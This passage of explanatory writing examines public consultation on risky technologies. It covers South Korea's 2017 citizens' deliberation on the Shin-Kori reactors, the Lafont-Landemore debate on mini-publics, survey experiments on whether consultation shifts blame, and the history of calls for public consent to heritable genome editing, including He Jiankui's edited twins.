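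The second consultation ran from May to October 2007. This time the government stated its preliminary view, that it should let private companies build new stations, and published its reasoning on costs and waste. About a thousand people attended deliberative events around the country. Greenpeace and other environmental groups withdrew, complaining that the consultation material was biased. A standards body for market research later upheld a complaint that some of the material could have led participants towards a particular answer. In January 2008 the government approved new stations.

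The court case therefore gave the public better information and delayed the decision by eighteen months, but did not change it. Sullivan could not rule on whether Britain needed nuclear power. In a later judgment about a third runway at Heathrow Airport, available from The National Archives, the court wrote that it "is concerned only with issues of legality". Judges can make a minister publish the cost estimates and wait for replies. A minister who does both and then decides badly must answer to Parliament and the voters, or to nobody if he has left office before the mistake is discovered. Companies are now building reactors at Hinkley Point and Sizewell under the policy that Greenpeace delayed.

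### South Korea: a pledge and a pause

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017. He had pledged to halt work on Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two large reactors on the south-east coast near Ulsan, as a step towards phasing out nuclear power. Four of the five main presidential candidates had promised a phase-out, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Energy policy at a crossroads in the Republic of Korea*. The Fukushima accident had frightened many Koreans, and in 2016 an earthquake had struck less than 50 kilometres from the Shin-Kori site.

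By the time Moon took office, however, builders had done nearly 30% of the work. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 1.6 trillion won, about $1.4 billion, had already been spent. The builders, the operator's trade union, nuclear engineers and many people living near the site opposed cancellation. In June Moon announced that the public would deliberate on the question. The board of the state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), then voted to suspend construction for three months, with one director against. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported that KHNP expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million).

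The government appointed a nine-member commission under Kim Ji-hyung, a former Supreme Court judge, to run the process. Its members came from the social sciences, science and technology, statistics and conflict management. Formally the commission could only make a recommendation, but Moon had promised to respect it. The citizens' role was somewhere between those of the two panels in the ammonia plant example, because they had no legal power to decide but everyone involved expected their vote to settle the matter.

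### How the 471 citizens reached a view

Participedia, an online database of public participation, describes the method in detail, drawing largely on the commission's own report. The commission began with a telephone survey of about 20,000 people, chosen at random within 160 groups defined by region, sex and age. It asked them what they thought of the reactors and whether they would take part in a deliberation. Of the 5,981 who were willing, it drew 500 at random so that the group matched the survey in sex, age and opinion. An orientation day in September drew 478 of them, and 471 stayed to the end.

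The participants had a month to study. Each received a 70-page sourcebook. The commission explained the process and the background in it, and the two sides each wrote a chapter making their case. Half the copies had these chapters in reverse order, so that neither side always came first. Experts checked the figures but not the arguments. The participants could also watch eleven video lectures and send in questions, and 92% took part in the online course.

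From October 13 to 15 the participants met at a training centre in Cheonan, south of Seoul. Their four sessions covered the general case for each side, safety and the environment, the economy, and the final choice. In each session, speakers for both sides gave presentations, the participants talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and every group then put one question to each side. In a group of ten, the hour allowed six minutes per person, and the groups spent part of it agreeing on their questions. Many participants complained afterwards that they had too little time for discussion.

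The commission surveyed opinion four times and asked about the reactors in three of the surveys. Its report, *Results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (2017), gives these figures:

| Survey | Resume construction | Stop for good | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by telephone | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, at the start of the forum | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, at the end | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
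| Fourth, when asked to choose one side | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

Support for resuming construction rose by about 21 percentage points, and support for stopping it rose by about 12. A pro-nuclear citizens' alliance (원자력살리기국민연대, 2017) welcomed the steady rise in support for construction as proof of what accurate information can do. The simplest explanation for both increases is that most undecided people made up their minds and nearly two thirds of those who did favoured construction, although these totals would not show whether anyone switched sides.

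For a simple random sample of 471, the margin of error on the final figure would be

1.96 × √(0.595 × 0.405 ÷ 471) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points either way. The majority was 9.5 points above half, so chance in drawing the sample is a poor explanation for it. The calculation cannot allow for the fact that all the participants had volunteered. The commission matched them to the population in age and opinion, but people who will give up a weekend to discuss reactors may differ from their neighbours in other ways.

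The participants also answered a question about nuclear power in general. Power Magazine reported that 53.2% wanted to reduce it, 35.5% to keep it at its existing level and 9.7% to expand it. On October 20 the commission recommended that the government finish the two reactors and reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power. Two days later Moon accepted both recommendations.

### Complaints about the process

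Supporters of nuclear power objected that the government had set up the commission to advise on two reactors, not on national energy policy. In an essay from the Korean magazine *Epi* (2017), which The Dissolve published in English, a reporter who opposed the reactors and supported the phase-out called the combined result of the two questions contradictory. The reporter cited a law professor's warning about "extremeness aversion", the tendency to avoid the options at either end. With two questions, participants could give something to each side.

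The participants may have wanted to compromise, but their answers are consistent. A country can finish the reactors it has started and build no more, which is roughly what Line 2 proposed in Sweden's 1980 referendum.

The essay is more persuasive about the sunk cost fallacy. The industry repeatedly reminded participants how much it had already spent, which was irrelevant because nobody could recover that money. It was legitimate, however, to argue that a partly built reactor costs less to finish than a new one costs to build. Moon had helped to create the problem by asking the question after construction was well under way. Austria had made the same mistake at Zwentendorf, at greater expense.

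Both sides complained about unequal treatment. The essay describes an industry that presented its case with polish, and campaigners who were badly prepared and sometimes rude to their opponents. An environmentalist who monitored the process blamed the government for doing little to compensate, although it knew that one side had far more money and expertise. The Korean Nuclear Society (한국원자력학회, 2017), which represents nuclear scientists and engineers, thought the campaigners were treated better. It said that it had challenged 19 statements in the campaigners' chapter of the sourcebook, and that the campaigners had corrected two, added the society's comments as notes to five, and left the other 12 unchanged in the version given to participants.

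The Society complained about particular pages and had good reason to want a referee to check arguments as well as numbers. An editor could not have corrected in a month what the campaigners complained about, which was decades of public funding for research and education.

The deliberation gave no special role to people living near the reactors. A sample proportional to population would include only about ten people from Ulsan, which has just over 2% of South Koreans. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) lists neglect of residents' views as one of the limits of the process. Many residents wanted the plant for its jobs and compensation payments and others feared it, so consulting them separately would not have given a simple answer. But they would bear most of the consequences if the national sample was wrong about safety.

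Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, counted the themes in the written comments on the final survey. Participants themselves brought up local people, companies and land 189 times, more than any other theme except nuclear power and renewable energy. The study material had hardly mentioned residents' claims, and one video lecture gave them a single sentence lasting about five seconds. Just before the final survey, however, a speaker against the reactors had described the suffering of people near other nuclear plants. Kim and Yim conclude that participants gave too much weight to the last thing they had heard.

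Their own figures allow another explanation. Of 90 mentions of compensation for residents, 71 came in comments on what should happen if construction stopped. Stopping would have deprived residents of payments they expected, whereas the final speech was about illness, relocation and the damage that nuclear plants do. At least some participants were probably thinking about who would lose from cancellation, a sensible question that the organisers had largely left out.

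In an interview two months later, one participant said the final survey had felt like a test she was obliged to study for. She thought the exercise looked like a plan to educate people who knew nothing about nuclear power. Another doubted whether one speaker, a local resident, belonged among the experts. The resident had sued over his family's illnesses, which he blamed on the nearby nuclear plant. Both participants had learned to treat formal expertise as the knowledge that counted. The organisers wanted an informed judgement from them, but their design kept some of the old deficit model.

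### Did Moon hand over his own decision?

The *Epi* essay's most serious charge is that Moon failed in his duty. Voters had elected him on a pledge to stop the reactors, and the essay argues that he should have kept it or taken responsibility for breaking it. Instead, he asked 471 people who had made no pledge and would go home afterwards. The National Assembly and the political parties did not step in either. When Moon resumed construction, he said that he was acting "in accordance with the outcome of the debate". His critics had to argue with the survey, whereas Jairam Ramesh had set out his own reasons for stopping GM brinjal in India so that people could dispute them.

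In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, James Fishkin, the American political scientist who devised the method, defended the process. He wrote that the choice was partly about values, and asked whose values technocrats would use if they decided alone. Ordinary polls record hasty opinions, and open meetings attract activists and lobbyists. In principle, a deliberative poll avoids both problems. Moon had also won with only 41% of the vote, on a platform with many other promises, so his election did not prove that most Koreans wanted to cancel these two reactors.

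The process ended a dispute that had stopped work on the site. The Korean Nuclear Society (한국원자력학회, 2017) thanked the participants and promised to listen more to opponents, but complained about unverified data and limits on which experts could take part. Campaigners against the reactors were bitterly disappointed but largely accepted the result. In the final survey, more than nine in ten participants said they would respect a decision they disagreed with. If Moon had directly ordered the reactors finished, his supporters might have felt betrayed, and an order to scrap them would probably have led to years of litigation.

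Neither argument fully rebuts the other, because one concerns who should take responsibility and the other concerns whether people accepted the outcome. Moon may plausibly have wanted to avoid blame, but he really did risk having to abandon a well-known pledge. Voters could punish only his party at elections, because the South Korean constitution limits presidents to a single five-year term.

### Lafont's case against giving mini-publics power

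Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University in the United States, gives the fullest argument for the critics' side. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she supports mini-publics that inform public debate, but opposes letting them make decisions for everyone else. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, people should be able to see the laws they must obey as their own. They need not agree with every law, but they must be able to demand reasons for it and to challenge it effectively.
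2. The members of a mini-public change their minds as they learn and deliberate, which is the purpose of holding one. Their final vote therefore no longer shows what the rest of the population thinks.
3. If that vote settles the matter, everyone else must go along with a judgement they have not reached themselves. They have no control over the people who made it, so Lafont calls this blind deference.
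4. The fact that members resemble the population does not justify such deference. They usually still disagree at the end, and someone who did not take part cannot know whether deliberation would have put her in the majority or the minority.
5. The members also owe her nothing. She can vote against a politician who ignores her interests, but has no comparable power over people chosen by lot.

She concludes that giving a mini-public the final decision takes power from citizens in general, even though a few citizens now exercise it. This is a shortcut because it skips the slow work of persuading everyone else.

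The fourth premise is strongest in the Shin-Kori case. Suppose a woman in Ulsan who worried about earthquakes was undecided in August 2017. In October she learns that 59.5% of the participants chose construction, but not whether those who shared her worries did. The percentage alone gives her no reason to change her mind. The published material could help her decide for herself, but she would need a month to study it, as the participants did.

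The second premise supports less than it seems to, because members of a parliament also learn things their voters do not know, and most people want them to. Lafont accepts this, so her argument depends mainly on control. She has to show that elections give voters much more control than other arrangements would.

### Landemore's reply

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University who later applied her ideas to AI, denies that they do. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that elections favour people who are ambitious, well connected and good at speaking. She considers selection by lot a more equal form of representation because it gives everyone the same chance of taking part. A majority could authorise it in advance, for instance by approving a constitution that includes assemblies chosen by lot. The members would then have a mandate without being elected individually.

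She also thinks that elections are a crude way of holding anyone to account. Voters choose every few years between packages of policies, know little about most laws, and often punish politicians for events outside their control. In her view, people defer to elected politicians almost as blindly as they would to an assembly. An assembly can be accountable in other ways, by publishing its proceedings and reasons, following strict rules on conflicts of interest, and replacing its members regularly. Citizens outside it should be able to put proposals on its agenda and force a referendum on its decisions.

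The referendum is her best reply to the third and fifth premises, because people who can overturn a decision are no longer deferring to it blindly. The Korean process included no such vote. Equal chances of selection are a weaker reply, because an adult in South Korea in 2017 had about a one in 85,000 chance of a place among the 500, and someone who is not selected has no more influence than before.

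Landemore's safeguards are also incomplete in Bovens's terms. The public could question and judge an assembly's reasons and reverse its decision, but the members would face no consequences unless they had been corrupt. Landemore can fairly say that this matters less for people who gain nothing from office and must live under the decision like everyone else. But the lack of consequences is more serious when a decision could cause a disaster years later, because a referendum cannot reverse an accident and somebody would then have to explain how it happened.

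Moon's arrangement avoided part of this difficulty because the government kept the legal power to decide, the safety regulator still had to license the reactors, and KHNP remained responsible for building and running them safely. Lafont's argument applies mainly to Moon's advance promise to accept the result. He could have treated the commission's report as evidence, given his own reasons for finishing the reactors, and asked the National Assembly to vote. That would have kept nearly everything of value in the deliberation while making somebody accountable for the choice.

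### What became of the reactors and the phase-out

Construction resumed in late 2017. KHNP set up a group of ordinary citizens to observe the work and suggest improvements, and Kim Yong-woo of *Asia Economy* reported that it was still recruiting members in its fifth year. Few of the earlier consultations had kept the public involved after the decision, although these observers were not the original participants and had no power to stop the work.

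The reactors, now called Saeul 3 and 4, should have begun commercial operation in 2021 and 2022. The regulator licensed Saeul 3 in December 2025. According to *South Korea* (2026), a profile by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, Saeul 3 first sustained a nuclear reaction in April 2026. It then shut down twice during tests, in August because of an operator's error and in September after a steam leak. Saeul 4 did not yet have a licence. The three-month suspension explains only a small part of the delay.

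The government followed the advice to reduce nuclear power for a shorter time. Moon cancelled plans for new reactors, but his successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, won the 2022 election promising to reverse the phase-out, and restarted two of the cancelled projects. In February 2025 the government adopted a plan to build two more large reactors and raise nuclear power's share of electricity from about 30% to 35.6% by 2038. Lee Jae-myung, who comes from Moon's party and prefers renewable energy, became president that June. In January 2026, after polls showed strong public support for nuclear power, his government confirmed the two reactors. In June, KHNP chose a site for them at Yeongdeok, on the east coast, according to World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026).

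None of these governments had a duty to explain why it no longer followed the second half of the 2017 advice. Public opinion had changed, and it would be odd to bind a country indefinitely to the view that 53.2% of a small sample held on one weekend. The first half was more likely to last because a finished reactor is harder to undo than a general policy.

In September 2026 Lee's government began another deliberation, on the role of nuclear power in the electricity plan to 2040. Environmental groups refused to nominate experts, saying the deliberation was a way to justify expansion. On November 23 three experts who favoured expansion walked out. According to Edaily (이데일리, 2026), the organisers planned to ask citizens about nuclear power's share of electricity in 2040, and the experts wanted a question about 2050 too.

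Two days later the organisers had to replace a public debate with a briefing by neutral experts. Ok Ki-won (옥기원, 2026), reporting on the dispute in the *Hankyoreh* newspaper, describes many empty seats at an event that began at 8.30 a.m. The citizens were only then starting to receive a 208-page sourcebook, about two weeks before their forum. On December 8, three days before the forum was due to open, the three experts agreed to return, as Kim Eun-jae (김은재, 2026) reported in *Segye Ilbo*.

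## Experiments on whether consultation shifts blame

Moon Jae-in followed his citizens' advice on the Shin-Kori reactors, and the British government went against most of the replies it received on gene-edited crops. Neither decision has led to an accident, so nobody can tell from these cases whether consultation would protect the decision makers from blame. Experimenters instead invent a decision that goes wrong, describe it to many people, randomly vary what they say about the consultation, and ask how much blame the decision maker deserves.

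### Two ways consultation might reduce blame

One theory is that consultation blurs responsibility by involving more people in the decision, which adds to the "problem of many hands." The other, from research on procedural fairness, is that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think those in charge listened first, and may then be slower to condemn it when it fails.

The theories make different predictions about an official who consults the public and then ignores the advice. If consultation reduces blame by blurring responsibility, this official should be blamed as much as one who never consulted, or more, because the public did not cause the decision and responsibility for it is at least as clear. If consultation reduces blame by letting people be heard, blame should still fall a little. Both theories predict less blame for an official who follows the advice, so that result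 alone cannot distinguish between them.

### The mayor of Middletown

*Do Public Consultations Reduce Blame Attribution?* (Kevins and Vis, 2023) reports two experiments that tested these predictions on American adults, with hypotheses registered in advance. In the first, 3,200 people read that the mayor of Middletown, an invented city short of money, wanted to cut funding for homeless shelters by 20%. A third read that the mayor went ahead "without a significant public debate". Another third read that the mayor held a town hall meeting, listened to everyone, explained the proposal and went ahead although most citizens opposed it. The rest read about the same meeting, but with most citizens in favour.

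In every version of the story, the number of shelter beds fell by almost a fifth and two homeless people froze to death that winter. Respondents rated how much blame the mayor deserved for the lost places and for the deaths, from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal), and the researchers averaged the two answers. Blame was 0.17 points lower when the mayor had consulted and most citizens had agreed, but the meeting made no detectable difference when most had objected.

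The second experiment, with 2,299 people, used a less partisan subject. A storm was coming, and the mayor wanted to reinforce a wall along the river bank. Some people preferred to reinforce the levee, and there was time for only one. Whichever the mayor chose, the flood broke through the other, destroyed much of the town and killed two people. This time the mayor sometimes kept to the original plan and sometimes dropped it, so the researchers could separate a mayor who gave way to the public from one who happened to agree with it. Taking both together, consulting and then doing what the majority wanted lowered blame by 0.28 points. The four combinations compare as follows with a mayor who took the same decision without consulting:

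| | Mayor kept to the plan | Mayor changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Most citizens agreed with the decision | 0.36 lower | 0.18 lower |
| Most citizens disagreed with it | No effect | 0.15 higher |

These effects are small, so a mayor who had consulted would still face nearly as much blame as one who had not. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied, was about 1.1 points in both experiments, so the two overall reductions were roughly 0.15 and 0.25 of a standard deviation. Average blame would fall by 0.17 points if 17 in every 100 people lowered their answer by one point and the rest did not change theirs.

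The rise of 0.15, when the mayor dropped a plan that the public supported, is also uncertain. There were about 380 people in each of the groups compared, which gives a margin of error of roughly

1.96 × 1.13 × √(2 ÷ 380) ≈ 0.16,

so the true effect could be zero.

Kevins and Vis think that blurred responsibility may be the main explanation, because listening to residents did not reduce blame for a mayor who then ignored them. If so, a meeting should reduce blame most when residents change the mayor's mind, because only then do they help cause the decision. But the reduction was twice as large when they endorsed her existing plan. The difference could be due to chance. Respondents also placed less blame on a mayor who changed course even when there had been no meeting, which left less blame for a meeting to remove.

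The experiments also did not include a mayor who knew, perhaps from an opinion poll, that most people agreed with her but had not held a meeting. The reduction in blame may therefore come entirely from doing what most people wanted, not from consulting them. The mayor's share of the blame fell slightly, but because the researchers did not ask how much blame the residents deserved, it is unclear whether that blame shifted to the people who had spoken at the meeting or disappeared.

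Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, found a similar reduction in an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Letting citizens take part in designing a service lowered the blame that government received for its failure when government delivered it alone, but made no difference when a private company was a partner. Consultation may therefore not reduce the blame government receives for failures of the technologies in the earlier cases, since a company usually builds and runs them.

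### When the government overrules a citizens' assembly

Other experimenters have studied whether people think a decision is fair and are willing to accept it, which is the first step in the procedural fairness theory. These studies do not measure blame, because nothing goes wrong in their scenarios.

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults about a proposal to pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Each respondent first said whether Ireland should adopt it, then read about a decision that went against that preference. The researchers wanted to know what would make people more willing to accept a decision they opposed. In some versions, a citizens' assembly had first made a recommendation, which parliament or a referendum then followed or overruled.

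*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Respondents read newspaper-style articles in which the Flemish government asked 50 randomly chosen citizens how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither, depending on the article. The table shows how respondents' ratings differed from those of people who read about a decision made without an assembly.

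| | Advice followed | Advice not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland: fairness, 0 to 10 | 0.96 higher | 0.45 higher |
| Ireland: acceptance, 0 to 10 | 0.58 higher | No clear effect |
| Flanders: fairness, 1 to 7 | 0.64 higher | 0.64 lower |
| Flanders: acceptance, 1 to 7 | 0.45 higher | 0.53 lower |

In both countries people responded much better when the government followed the advice. When it did not, the Irish respondents still thought the process a little fairer than one with no assembly, while the Flemish respondents thought it less fair and also trusted their government less.

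Part of the difference may come from the design. The final decision went against every Irish respondent, so whenever parliament or the voters overruled the assembly, the assembly had agreed with the respondent. These respondents at least learned that fellow citizens had studied the question and shared their view. The Flemish researchers drew the recommended measures at random, so most of their respondents did not have that consolation. Irish people are also more used to citizens' assemblies, and to governments that act on only some recommendations.

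Van Dijk and Lefevere describe an earlier laboratory game with a result similar to the Flemish one. In Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2008), one player divided $20 and the other always received $3. People who had been allowed to speak before the division thought it less fair than people who had not, apparently because having a say had raised their expectations.

Governments often do not adopt every recommendation. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics in which about four in ten saw all their recommendations carried out, five in ten saw some and one in ten saw none. In their experiment, adopting only one of an assembly's two measures led to ratings 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than deciding without an assembly, though they had not planned this comparison in advance. The French government rejected 53% of the recommendations of a citizens' convention on climate and weakened or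 altered another 37%, according to figures quoted by Germann and colleagues. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant 2021) reports that the members gave the government's response 3 out of 10. The members had spent months on the work, so their disappointment does not show how other French people felt.

The Irish experiment also bears on the argument between Lafont and Landemore about assemblies and referendums. A final decision by referendum raised ratings of fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.2, more than an assembly did even when its advice was followed. Whether politicians or voters overruled the assembly made no difference. Nearly all of the assembly's effect came from people with little trust in politicians, and those with more trust rated the process the same with or without an assembly.

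Together with the Middletown results, these findings give officials a reason to consult mainly when they expect the public to agree with them. None of the experiments tested what happens when an official rejects the advice and then publishes a careful explanation, which is what a duty to respond would require. The mayor of Middletown explained her views, but she did so at the meeting, before she had decided.

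### Handing the work to someone else

Experimenters have studied delegation and contracting, which add people to carry out a decision, for longer than consultation, which adds advisers. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged roads in an invented town and told each of them one of four things about who managed the repairs. Respondents then rated how much they blamed local politicians, from 0 to 100.

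| What people read about road maintenance | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed it | 75.4 |
| A unit inside the local government managed it | 76.4 |
| A private company managed it under contract | 77.9 |
| The politicians managed it themselves | 80.6 |

James and colleagues expected contracting to reduce blame, but they found no statistically significant reduction. Delegating the work to an internal unit did significantly reduce blame, by about four points compared with politicians managing it themselves. James and colleagues suggest that English voters dislike private firms in public services and blame politicians for hiring them. However, the evidence that the two arrangements differ is thin, because the gap between them was only 1.5 points and, as the researchers acknowledge in a note, not statistically significant. With 250 people in each group, the experiment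 could not reliably detect differences smaller than about four points. No arrangement brought blame below the level among people who had read nothing about the subject, so the safest option for a politician was not to raise it.

Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "Citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 3,600 people in England, Hong Kong and South Korea. They found that contracting out did reduce blame, unlike in the first study. The effects were generally weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea, which they attribute to cultural differences. The first study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, though English opinion may also have changed.

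Besides making these arrangements in advance, politicians have to choose what to say after a failure, and the public may notice if they shift the blame. *Judging the blame game* (Nowlan, 2025) examines how citizens react to blame shifting in public services. *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) reports a series of survey experiments on crises, in which leaders who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who shifted it, because people thought better of their leadership. An official who answers critics by pointing to the consultation could therefore lose more support than the consultation had gained.

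### From a flood in Middletown to a catastrophe

Kevins and Vis list several limits of their method: their respondents were bystanders, they heard only one account of events, and a single page of the survey separated the decision from the deaths. Nuclear waste or an altered gene might cause harm decades after the decision, when few people may remember who was consulted. Even in the experiments, a few minutes after reading the story, 22% of the Irish respondents could not correctly say whether a citizens' assembly had taken part, and 40% had the final decision wrong. Some of them were just reading carelessly. But a consultation that people have forgotten can't affect whom they blame unless somebody reminds them of it, and after a real disaster the officials, the company and the opposition would each remind them in their own way.

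The size of the harm may matter too. Two people died in each Middletown story, and the researchers never varied the number. After a larger disaster, people might spread blame more widely because so many organisations had failed, or they might want one person to answer for it and give no weight to the public meeting. The kind of decision could also matter. Most residents can form a view on a shelter budget, and perhaps on a levee. If a reactor failed, they might think that asking the public whether it was safe was itself negligent.

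The nearest evidence on large-scale harm comes from a Swiss study, *Public Accountability beyond Institutional Control*, which asked 1,652 people about public institutions that had failed to prevent a crisis caused by private firms. People blamed the institutions when they strongly believed that the institutions had helped cause the crisis and had been able to control it. They also assigned more blame if they thought that governing such risks was the institutions' duty. How well the institutions accounted for their conduct made no difference. The study was a quasi-experiment, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the other studies. If its findings are right, though, the head of the regulator in the ammonia plant case would gain little from having consulted twenty residents, because the public would ask whether checking the tank was her job.

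The direction of the main finding probably applies to dangerous technologies too, since people in three countries, answering different questions about different subjects, responded better to officials who followed public advice than to officials who ignored it. The figures of 0.17 and 0.28 are not transferable and can't be used to predict who would be blamed for a meltdown or an epidemic.

A better test would tell people about the decision long before they hear of the disaster. Researchers could describe a proposal to license a hazardous plant and vary how the decision was made. The regulator might decide alone, decide alone knowing from a poll that most people agreed, follow a citizens' panel, overrule the panel with published reasons, or be required to obey it. A year later, the researchers would tell the same people about an accident at the plant. They would vary the number of deaths and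 let the regulator and her critics give competing accounts of the consultation. They would then ask separately how much the regulator, the company, the panel members and the legislators were to blame, and which of them should resign or pay.

Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the shelter experiment, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need about

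2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.12 ÷ 0.17)² ≈ 680 people,

or 3,400 for the five versions, after allowing for everyone who dropped out during the year. Finding out whether the number of deaths changed the effect by the same amount would take twice as many groups, each twice as large. Even then the respondents would know that nobody had been hurt. Surveys around real chemical plants and dams after accidents would avoid that problem, but they would bring another, because officials tend to consult about the projects that people already distrust.

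## Heritable human genome editing: the call for public consent since 2015

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, an egg or a sperm cell. It mainly affects the resulting child and that child's descendants, who can't be consulted beforehand as a city's residents can before a laboratory opens. In 2015 a group of leading scientists nevertheless said it should go ahead only if society agreed. Three years later a Chinese researcher announced the birth of edited twins.

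### Treating a patient and changing a family

The best-known editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a short piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. The enzyme cuts there, and when the cell repairs the cut, it often disables the gene. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands.

Doctors already edit genes in patients. In 2025, a baby with a potentially lethal disorder received a customised base-editing treatment (The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). This is somatic editing, which changes ordinary body cells. The patient's children do not inherit the change, so regulators can weigh the risks and benefits for one person, as with any gene therapy. Treated patients can still pass the original mutation to their children (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*).

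An edit to an early embryo can reach every cell in the body, including the future eggs or sperm, so a cut in the wrong place can also pass to later generations. If the edit misses some of the embryo's cells, the child will have a mixture of edited and unedited tissue, known as mosaicism.

Most families at risk have an alternative, because a clinic can test embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and transfer one without the mutation. Suppose one parent has a disorder that a single faulty copy of a gene causes. Each embryo usually has an even chance of escaping it, so the chance that four embryos all carry it is

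0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%, and the couple may be able to try again. Editing would matter most to the few couples who cannot produce an unaffected embryo at all, for example because both have the same disease and it comes from two faulty copies.

### "Broad societal consensus"

In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington. Ten of the twelve members of its organising committee were scientists or doctors. David Baltimore, who had once complained about Cambridge's rules on recombinant DNA, chaired the committee, and Paul Berg was a member.

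*On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the closing statement of the National Academies committee, supported laboratory research on embryos and the somatic treatment of patients. It called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Regulators would also have to oversee any use. The committee thought that no proposal yet met these tests and that the question should be revisited regularly.

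The committee did not define whose consensus counted, how to measure it, or who would announce it. It wrote that each nation had the authority to regulate, but that the human genome "is shared among all nations". If consensus had to be worldwide, one large country could block the rest, but if each nation decided for itself, an edited person could still move abroad and have children there. The committee asked the academies to create an international forum that would include patients, disabled people, faith leaders and the general public. According to the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015), the academies' presidents welcomed the request to lead the discussion, so scientific bodies would run the forum as well.

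Britain had settled a related question ten months earlier, when the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial donation. Many people still objected, some on religious grounds, so this was hardly a consensus, but voters could find out how their own MP had voted.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium. They wanted broad consensus within any country that planned to proceed, and left that country's authorities to judge whether it existed. The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'* replied that people disagree too deeply to reach one, starting with the status of the embryo. The American law professor Alta Charo called a global consensus "simply impossible" and asked whether polling or voting would establish it.

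The Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis served on the 2015 committee and signed the moratorium call. In her 2019 essay *Human Genome Editing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, she quotes Charo and replies that consensus means neither unanimity nor majority rule, and that the process of seeking it may matter most. Consensus in this sense is a reasonable aim for a public debate. It is a poor condition for a licence because a regulator could check whether a hearing had taken place, but not whether a society had finished deliberating.

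### From consensus to public input

The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017), the report of an American committee that Charo co-chaired, replaced the test with ten criteria. It proposed permitting trials of heritable editing only under a regulatory framework that met them all. Doctors could use editing only to prevent a serious disease, where no reasonable alternative existed, and only to convert a gene to a version that is common in the population and associated with ordinary health. They would also have to follow the health of later generations. The ninth criterion required continued reassessment of benefits and risks with "broad ongoing participation and input by the public".

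A lack of agreement was enough to stop the work under the 2015 statement, but the 2017 criteria let the authorities go ahead even if most people objected, as long as they kept listening to the public. Marcy Darnovsky, the director of a campaign group, said that the 2017 report "dispenses with the idea of meaningful public participation" (the Center for Genetics and Society's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*). This is an exaggeration, since the committee did ask for participation, although public opposition could no longer stop the work.

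The new test made accountability easier, because a named agency could apply most of the ten criteria and defend its decision in court or before a legislature. Nobody could have been responsible for certifying a consensus. In the United States this advantage was theoretical, because Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing any trial of heritable editing. The committee admitted that terms such as "serious disease" were vague and that societies would interpret them differently.

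### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui (He is the surname) was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in 2018, and another couple had a third edited child in 2019.

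The girls had no inherited disease that the edit could prevent. Washing the sperm before IVF already protects a child from the father's infection, though Chinese rules barred these couples from the alternative fertility treatments, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022). He Jiankui wanted to copy a natural variant of CCR5 that protects some Europeans from HIV, but he produced new mutations whose effects nobody had tested, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene in at least some of her cells. His experiment therefore met neither the 2015 conditions nor the 2017 criteria.

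The consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine project, and couples who withdrew after the first IVF cycle might have to repay the costs. He Jiankui also presented an approval from the ethics committee of a private hospital in Shenzhen, but the hospital said it had never approved the work and that the signatures looked forged.

He had prepared carefully for the public reaction. He recorded YouTube videos with help from an American publicist, and he and his colleagues published ethical principles for embryo editing in a journal that later retracted them. He told the Associated Press that "society will decide what to do next," but he had already made the decision that mattered.

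In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious condition present at birth, and 60% to lower the risk of a serious disease later in life. Only the second figure is relevant to HIV, and neither question mentioned an untested mutation or a forged approval, so the survey does not show public support for what he did.

### One rogue scientist, or the norms of the field?

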